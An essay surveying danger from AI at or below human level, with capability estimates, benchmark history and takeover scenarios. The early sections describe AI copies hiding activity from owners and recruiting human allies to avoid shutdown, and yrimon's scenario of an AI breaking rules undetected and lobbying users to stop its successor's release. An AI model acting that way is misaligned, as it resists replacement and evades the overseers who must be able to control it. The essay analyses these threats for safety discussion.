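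Sotala suggests several reasons why people might deliberately free an AI or put it in charge of something important. A company might do it for profit or to keep up with competitors, and a criminal or terrorist might do it to cause harm. Others might think the AI deserved its freedom, trust it completely, or be close to death and have nothing to lose. An AI could also gain control without formal authority. If it advised a company's managers and had never been wrong, none of them would want to risk their job by overruling it.

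People can also supply abilities that an AI lacks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential threat when it has advanced capabilities, can make plans, and understands how power works. One reply is that the AI needs only the advanced capabilities, because a government or a group of conspirators could provide the planning and political judgement. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own. Its makers spent years planning the operation and gathering intelligence, and the worm did the technical work.

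This kind of partnership has weaknesses that a fully independent AI would not have. People can direct only so many systems at once, and they have to communicate with the AI and with one another, which leaves evidence that investigators could find. But the partnership could arrive years earlier than a fully independent AI, because it doesn't require AI that is good at strategy.

People can raise the danger threshold as well as lower it. Faster vaccine production, fewer nuclear weapons and more secure software would each raise the capability an AI needs to do the same damage. These measures would do less to stop a superintelligence, which might find a way around them. The contributor who made the 2022 argument similarly worries that what people learn from surviving weak AI will be of little use against strong AI.

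### The argument from numbers

Even an AI no smarter than a person would have a huge advantage, because its owners could copy it. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that human-level AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers if they worked together. He reasons that training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that has just trained one already has the machines to run a huge number of copies.

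Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needed for AI by comparing it with the brain and other biological systems. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

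10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, which could soon bring their number into the billions. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky thinks the AIs could keep people from switching off their computers by winning over human allies, or by hiding what they were doing on their owners' machines. He also doubts that competing companies would restrain one another's AIs, because the AIs might cooperate across company lines. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions can go from isolated trouble to open fighting very quickly.

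Current training runs are much smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. The largest known run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced xAI's Grok 4. For a run of that size, his method gives about 160,000 copies. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a newer model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would give about 410,000 copies.

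But AI companies now have far more computing power than a single training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, they could support 34 million copies at Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second each. Chips running AI models typically reach only about 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so 2 to 10 million is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, which implies something like 10 to 100 million copies worldwide.

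All these results depend on the guess that a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Cotra's central estimate was about ten times higher, which would mean a tenth as many copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* avoids this guess by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In late 2025, OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. By a second estimate, based on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a central estimate of 7 million.

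The same conversion works for the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 500 million tokens a second on tasks with a lot of background text. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, that is the work of 5 million to 54 million people. With short requests, the chips could produce 40 times as many tokens.

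| Basis of the estimate | Number of copies or equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions for about 2036 | 300 million |
| Largest known training run, by Karnofsky's method | 160,000 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 2–10 million |
| OpenAI's token output in late 2025 | 7 million (90% range: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Nvidia's newest chips worldwide at the end of 2025, on long tasks | 5–54 million |

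These numbers are rising fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*, has suggested 100 million human-equivalents soon after AGI arrives. Karnofsky's figure was much too high for the computing used to train today's models, but it may not be for the computing that will exist when AI reaches human level.

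Karnofsky assumed that each copy could do anything a remote worker can. If the copies are less capable, having more of them makes up for it only on some kinds of work. Extra copies help when a job divides into separate pieces and success is easy to recognise, as in searching a large program for security flaws. They help much less when every copy has the same weakness. For example, if one copy orders eggs for a café that can't cook them, a million copies would probably make the same mistake.

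A large number of copies would also need a shared goal to act together as a force. Most copies of today's models work for different customers on unrelated tasks and have no common plan.

### Three accounts of disaster from limited systems

yrimon, in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, describes how the copies might come to have one. Each copy of a model may pursue whatever task its user sets without sharing any goal with the others, in which case people could use some copies to guard against the rest. Giving the copies a shared memory, training them on long projects and letting them delegate work to one another would make a common goal more likely.

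The AI that yrimon fears has such a goal and can sometimes break rules without getting caught, but it has not solved the alignment problem. It therefore can't be sure that a more powerful AI, even an improved version of itself, would want the same things. A successor would be as much a threat to it as to people, so it might make desperate attempts to stop its developers from releasing one, such as trying to persuade all its users to lobby politicians against the next model. yrimon thinks people would cause this by developing AI at full speed and giving it more tools, more freedom and ways to think unobserved. yrimon gives no probability, but says this might happen if nobody intervenes.

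One commenter thinks AI is unlikely to resist its replacement in this way. A model trained to do what each user asks might help build its successor whether or not they shared any goals. Another points out that an AI would need people to maintain its power supply and computers until robots could do so. Robots still do little repair work, so this is a good reason to doubt that a weak AI would try to kill everyone soon. The lobbying example is also harmless in itself. yrimon argues more convincingly that weak AIs would act early than that they would kill anyone. In a more dangerous scenario from Sotala, many mediocre AIs attack because each suspects that a rival is ahead, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

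titotal, who thinks a hostile takeover would require far more than human ability, is more worried about AI that is helpful and incompetent. In a story from 2025, titotal imagines a company that dismisses nearly all its architects and has customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. The designs look wonderful. One apartment block turns out to have no boiler room, a basement in the wrong place for the pipes, and windows that let in far too much heat in summer. The developer still makes a profit, because the design cost almost nothing and the tenants have nowhere else to go. Other companies do the same to therapy, teaching and air traffic control, until a few exhausted experts are holding everything together. Finally, officials connect an AI warning system to the nuclear arsenal. It has performed well in over a million hours of simulations, but it mistakes some balloons for missiles and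 starts a war.

The AI in this story is unreliable, lacks an expert's sense of context, and has no goal of harming anyone. People cause the damage by believing the hype, getting rid of those who could have spotted its mistakes, and letting a few technology companies gain control of the government and media. titotal thinks this is very unlikely to happen, partly because the public already distrusts these companies and would demand regulation. But titotal finds it more plausible than the usual stories of AI takeover, because it requires much less of the AI and could happen even if the AI's goals were entirely good.

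AI has improved a great deal since 2025, but titotal argues that better AI won't solve the problem if people's confidence in it grows even faster. Suppose an AI gets 5% of its decisions wrong and people catch 90% of the errors, leaving 0.5% of decisions as uncorrected mistakes. A later version gets only 0.5% wrong, but people trust it so much that they catch just 10% of the errors, leaving 0.45%. If people also let the new version make ten times as many decisions, they will suffer nine times as many uncorrected mistakes.

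Kendiukhov imagines stronger systems than titotal does. They are slightly better than people in the fields that matter and can do original science, so this is not strictly a case of danger below human level. But they cannot improve themselves rapidly, have no overwhelming advantage, and have openly bad goals. A competent civilisation would catch them. He compares them to an ordinary chess player whose opponent keeps forgetting the rules.

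Most of the human failures in Kendiukhov's scenarios are mundane. A minister orders a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's competitiveness. A company rejects a safety technique that would add 2% to its costs. People who notice an AI gathering resources or manipulating its users raise the alarm, and their employer treats the warning as a personnel problem. Others openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting, agree with its aims or expect to make money. Kendiukhov thinks writers usually imagine a brilliant AI because they assume its opponents are reasonably competent. He gives no probability for his own scenarios, saying only that they are "not negligibly improbable", and accepts that scenarios with more competent people may be more likely.

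A commenter replies that if AI can't rapidly improve itself, it is much less likely to kill everyone, because the chaos it caused would also damage the AI industry. Developing advanced models requires chip factories, research laboratories and a working internet, and a disaster could wreck these while leaving many people alive. The commenter imagines a weak AI that is good at hacking but bad at writing secure programs. Scams, viruses and sabotaged software make the internet almost unusable, people go back to pen and paper, and factories mostly stop making chips, which prevents anyone from building stronger AI.

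## How quickly machines cross the range of human ability

How long people live with weak AI, whether useful or dangerous, depends on how quickly machines pass from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able. Yudkowsky has long argued that they will do so almost at once. He puts a "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence, very far from a mouse, because the two humans have the same kind of brain and nearly the same genes. People tend to imagine wide gaps between all three.

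Scott Alexander described what this might mean for AI. If machines reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, they might reach an average person's on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's on January 2. Alexander found the argument convincing until he saw evidence Katja Grace had gathered at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In many fields, machines had taken decades to get from mediocre human performance to the best.

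### Games and image recognition

AI Impacts published these dates in 2020:

| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach or approach the top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

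Chess has the best data because players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. Beginners are rated about 800. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human in 2006, was rated 2851, more than five times 400 points higher.

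AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the start date of the crossing from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, and so lasts 49 years. It would last 40 years if it ended with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show which player was stronger overall.

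The same ratings suggest that the progress of chess programs did not speed up or slow down much around human level. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best was rated 3558. The comparison is rough, since the later ratings come mainly from programs playing one another. But programs seem to have taken so long to cross the human range in chess because that range is wide.

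*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. The evidence for when they surpassed the best human players is firmer. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100.

In draughts, the crossing starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and ends with Chinook, which drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before cancer forced him to withdraw. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so it may not quite have reached the top of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) also allows for a later start, which would shorten the crossing to a little over 33 years.

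The evidence for the StarCraft dates is weaker. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II, against a professional who ranked about 13th that year. AlphaStar could also control its units faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly accepts that this advantage was why it won.

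In the ImageNet test, a player makes five guesses about each photograph and scores if one is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets beginner level at a 19% error rate, the median of five people who tried the test, and top human level at 5.1%, the rate of a volunteer who had practised on hundreds of images. A neural network called AlexNet passed beginner level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft network passed the volunteer in 2015. Nobody trains for years at this test, so the best possible human error rate may be lower than 5.1%.

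The answer depends on the endpoints chosen. The weakest of the five beginners got 26% wrong, and the winner of the 2011 contest had already matched that, so measuring from that score adds a year. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts in 2013, when machines made about twice as many errors as people, and stops in 2017, when they made half as many. A year's difference hardly matters in chess, but it changes the ImageNet figure by a third. The same essay finds that machines took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable at a simple form of poker.

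### Why the human range might be so wide

Alexander considers several explanations, which have different implications for general AI. Grace's explanation is that everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations. Two engines of the same design can perform very differently if one has several damaged parts, and the same may be true of brains. If so, the similarity between human brains doesn't imply that people are close in ability, and machines could take a long time to cross the human range in general reasoning as well as in chess. Alexander accepts that this may explain why people differ, but he doesn't think it explains why the differences are at all comparable to the gap between a person and a mouse.

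Another possibility is that brains did not evolve to play chess or to do the mental arithmetic in Knight Lee's comparison. Alexander imagines a child who has a powerful computer but can use it only to play *Minecraft*, and must build a calculator out of the game's blocks. Similarly, people who are bad at chess may be using very little of their brains' power, and champions much more. If so, machines should cross the human range slowly in artificial skills and quickly in natural ones, such as seeing. Progress on ImageNet fits that prediction, but driving is a counterexample. It relies on natural skills, yet when Alexander was writing, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

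Alexander also suggests that machines may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so that their average stays within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, reacted faster than people but coped badly with ice and animals. If a job had ten parts, and a machine took one year to cross the human range on each part but started a new part only every three years, it would take 28 years to go from worse than people at every part to better at every part. On this account, general AI could take a long time to surpass people at whole jobs even if it mastered each skill quickly. He still finds it surprising that the average would fall within the human range so often.

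Alexander's last explanation is that humans are so far above other animals that even small relative differences between people are large in absolute terms. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would pass the chimpanzee in year 5, the average person in year 25 and Einstein in year 50. This would mean slow progress through the human range in common sense, planning and politics. But it also suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, since evolution raised it so far in so little time. He compares intelligence with the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

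The 50-year figure also depends on the project's score rising by the same amount each year. If the score doubled every five years, it would go from the average person's level to Einstein's in five years instead of 25. Spending on AI and the computing used to train it have grown roughly exponentially, so AI could cross even a wide range of human ability quickly.

One reader, a strong player of both chess and Go, thinks that how quickly machines cross the human range depends on what limits progress in a field. Chess programs were limited mainly by how many moves ahead they could search, so they improved gradually as processors did. Go programs needed better methods and improved suddenly when researchers found them. By this reasoning, general AI would improve smoothly if it mostly needs more computing power, and abruptly if it needs a new idea.

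### Mathematics and programming since 2021

In about five years, language models went from a child's level in mathematics to helping settle a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve. In October 2021, OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55% of a set of primary-school word problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60%. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's programs scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. In 2026, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

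These endpoints are as debatable as the ones in chess. If we count from 1964, when Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could solve school algebra problems written in a limited form of English, the crossing took over 60 years. The upper endpoint is also unclear, because AI can help settle a long-open problem without being better than mathematicians at every part of their work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

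Competitive programming allows a cleaner comparison because human contestants have rankings. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system would rank near the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved eleven. AI systems thus went from the level of the median contestant to the top in about three and a half years, although the median contestant is already a much better programmer than most adults.

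### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress differently, by keeping the human standard roughly fixed at a skilled professional and varying the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

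The version that METR used until late 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired people with about five years' experience to attempt them, typically four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no reliable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI several times on every task and fitted a curve:

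log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A better AI has a higher α, and β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the first rate it grows 3.6-fold a year, and at the second about 7-fold.

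The latest time horizons are very uncertain because the best models can do most of METR's tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

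Success half the time is also a low standard, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. If METR's curve held for very short tasks, the horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds. METR does not try to measure the 99% horizon, because it would need many more short tasks.

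METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score them all, that none involves dealing with other people, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also thinks METR's human sample is too small and drawn too much from its own network. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from the benchmark with real tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The projections are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

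Part of that gap arises because METR's professionals are new to each task, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three or four times too long, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

METR has since added longer and less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that ability on some tasks was still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations,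 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Jumps and "emergent abilities"

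In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that small models did no better than chance on many tasks, while models above a certain size suddenly did well. Some people took this as a sign that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded in 2023 with their work on all-or-nothing scoring. They found that, in one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules.

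Later work found that both sides were partly right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, even when the scoring gave partial credit, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain accuracy, and then improved gradually. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task brings out the ability in weaker models, which can help developers predict when it will appear without that training. A single skill can therefore start abruptly, but these experiments do not show a model becoming good at most things at once.

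The choice of scale can also make progress look more or less sudden. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

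The historical record contains some large steps but few enormous ones. In 2012, AlexNet misclassified about 16% of its images, when no other team had got below 25%. Even so, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered only two years. AlphaGo was a bigger leap, but it followed decades of fairly steady improvement in Go programs.

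The capabilities of recent language models may have jumped a little. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast that METR's longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within a month, the longest horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, with a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. However, *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning problems and finds that a single smooth curve fits the models from June 2023 to February 2026 very well, though it relies on AI estimates of how long the problems take humans.

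Some apparent jumps in ability come from gaps between public releases. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the jump looks more like the start of a period of faster progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is a large acceleration, but progress at this rate would not come close to crossing the whole human range in a day.

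### Whether the crossing is getting shorter

Machines now seem to cross the range of human ability much faster than they used to on tasks with clear answers. They took three to five decades in the classic board games, but about five years in mathematics and less than four in competitive programming.

However, the list of completed crossings exaggerates the change because it omits fields where machines are still in the middle of the range, such as driving in all conditions. A field where machines reached beginner level in 2015 can be on the list today only if they crossed the range in 11 years or less, whereas chess programs had half a century. But this bias can't explain the results in mathematics and programming, which many people expected to be among the last skills that machines would master.

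Games and examinations are poor measures of general ability because they are unusually easy for a machine to practise. A test can mislead even about the one skill it covers. Machines passed the best human score on ImageNet in 2015, yet AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people were still better at recognising objects in real use almost nine years later. The test was misleading partly because nobody had measured how difficult its pictures were for people.

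No one has a comparable scale for general ability, but language models have been doing a wide range of tasks since 2022 and are still worse than ordinary professionals at some of them. They have spent four years inside the human range, which rules out the fastest version of Yudkowsky's prediction for this kind of AI. A different kind, such as the one Byrnes expects, might still cross the range very quickly.

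## Uneven ability and what counts as below human level

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model also gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that every AI failed in the spring. But when testers had it control a simulated household robot later that month, it failed to put any laundry in the washing machine. Whether such a system counts as below human level depends on how we combine its scores on different tasks.

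### Four ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a test measures ten abilities as percentages of human level, and a system scores 100% on nine and 1% on the tenth.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 100 + 1) / 10 | 90% |
| Geometric mean | (100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) | 63% |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9/100 + 1/1) | 9% |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 1% |

The arithmetic mean measures how well the system does on average if each task needs only one ability and all ten kinds of task are equally common. A strength in one area then fully offsets a weakness in another.

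The geometric mean is more suitable when every task needs all ten abilities and each multiplies the value of the others. Halving any one score lowers the mean by about 7%, whether that score falls from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%.

The harmonic mean applies if the scores are speeds and a project has ten stages, each using a different ability. A person who spends a day on each stage finishes in ten days. The system takes nine days for the nine stages it is good at and 100 days for the one it is bad at, so it works at about 9% of human speed.

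If a job requires a certain standard in every ability, the system's lowest score determines whether it can do the job. If the standard is 50%, this system fails, and improving the other nine abilities won't help.

Averages can also mislead when scores go above 100%. A calculator that scored 1,000% on arithmetic and zero on nine other abilities would average 100%, which is human level. Testers can prevent this by capping each score at 100%, but the average then doesn't reflect superhuman strengths, which may matter most for danger.

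### The scores in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a capped arithmetic mean of scores on ten abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and only a system with all 100 counts as AGI. The average therefore tracks progress, but whether a system counts as AGI depends on its weakest ability.

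| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
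| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 23 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Three abilities did not improve. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and neither earned any of the four points for avoiding made-up answers. One way to test for made-up answers is to ask about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought.

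The geometric mean would be zero for both models, because each scores zero on at least one ability, so it would show no progress between them. It is also very sensitive near the bottom of the scale. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would be about 39%.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it couldn't remember anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

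*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its precise human reference group and for building on a century of experience with human tests. But it finds one important ambiguity about whether a system must act on its own initiative or only respond to prompts. The definition also specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so two careful testers could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this approach because developers can train a model on fixed questions.

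As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* listed no scores for that year's models. Newer models would probably do better on at least the reasoning section, where GPT-5 lost a point for failing to work out unstated rules from feedback. Later models have become very good at that.

### Tests on which AI still trails people

People's lead over AI on a test can disappear within months. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best AI scored 0.26%. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

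A gap remains only with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries over only the notes a model chooses to write from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with this software GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, Fable 5.2 81.2%, and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, compared with 97.5% when its reasoning carries over. The scores with reasoning carried over are probably the fairer comparison with people, who remember their last move without writing it down. The standard software tests how well a model performs when it must choose what to record for later.

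The human standard on these tests is not obvious either. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which excludes everyone who gave up. It originally used the second-best player's result, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the standard depend too much on one lucky run.

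*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 100% human score on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solved at least part of it. The writer knows of nobody who has solved the whole set alone. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is therefore below that of a group of people, but may well be above that of any one of them.

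AI is much further behind on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra has a published score yet, and either might do considerably better.

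This test compares AI with specialists in their own fields. An architect who had to animate the advertisement, edit the sound and model the ring would probably fail most of the projects too. A typical adult might score well below 15.8% on the whole set, though nobody has tested this. AI may therefore already score higher on the index than most individuals would, while remaining far below the specialists who together did the original work.

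The Center for AI Safety also found that AI did no worse on the index's longer projects, whereas METR's time horizons depend on AI doing worse on tasks that take people longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, at least across such varied work.

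Even a much higher score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or takes a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much professional work.

The laundry failure comes from a test of robot control that the research company Artificial Analysis published on November 25. Nine models wrote programs to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks. All nine models steered perfectly through a warehouse, but none loaded any laundry. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher,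 they placed only five dishes in the rack. Their main problem was grasping objects.

The report gives no score for people directing the same robot, so the robot and its controls may have caused some of the failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 or a later Astra model stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten and took four minutes instead of nearly seventeen.

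### When one skill can replace another

A low score matters less if a system can get the same result in another way. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, it made up for its weaker judgement of each position by examining about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster examines perhaps three. If looking ahead one more turn multiplies the number of positions by six, that advantage is worth about ten extra turns, since 6¹⁰ is about 60 million.

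Search could replace judgement in chess because the game has exact rules, so a program can try a move in memory, see what might follow and take it back. A manager can't test a decision to dismiss half the staff this way. Even in other board games, search sometimes takes too much computation. Go programs needed better methods because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess.

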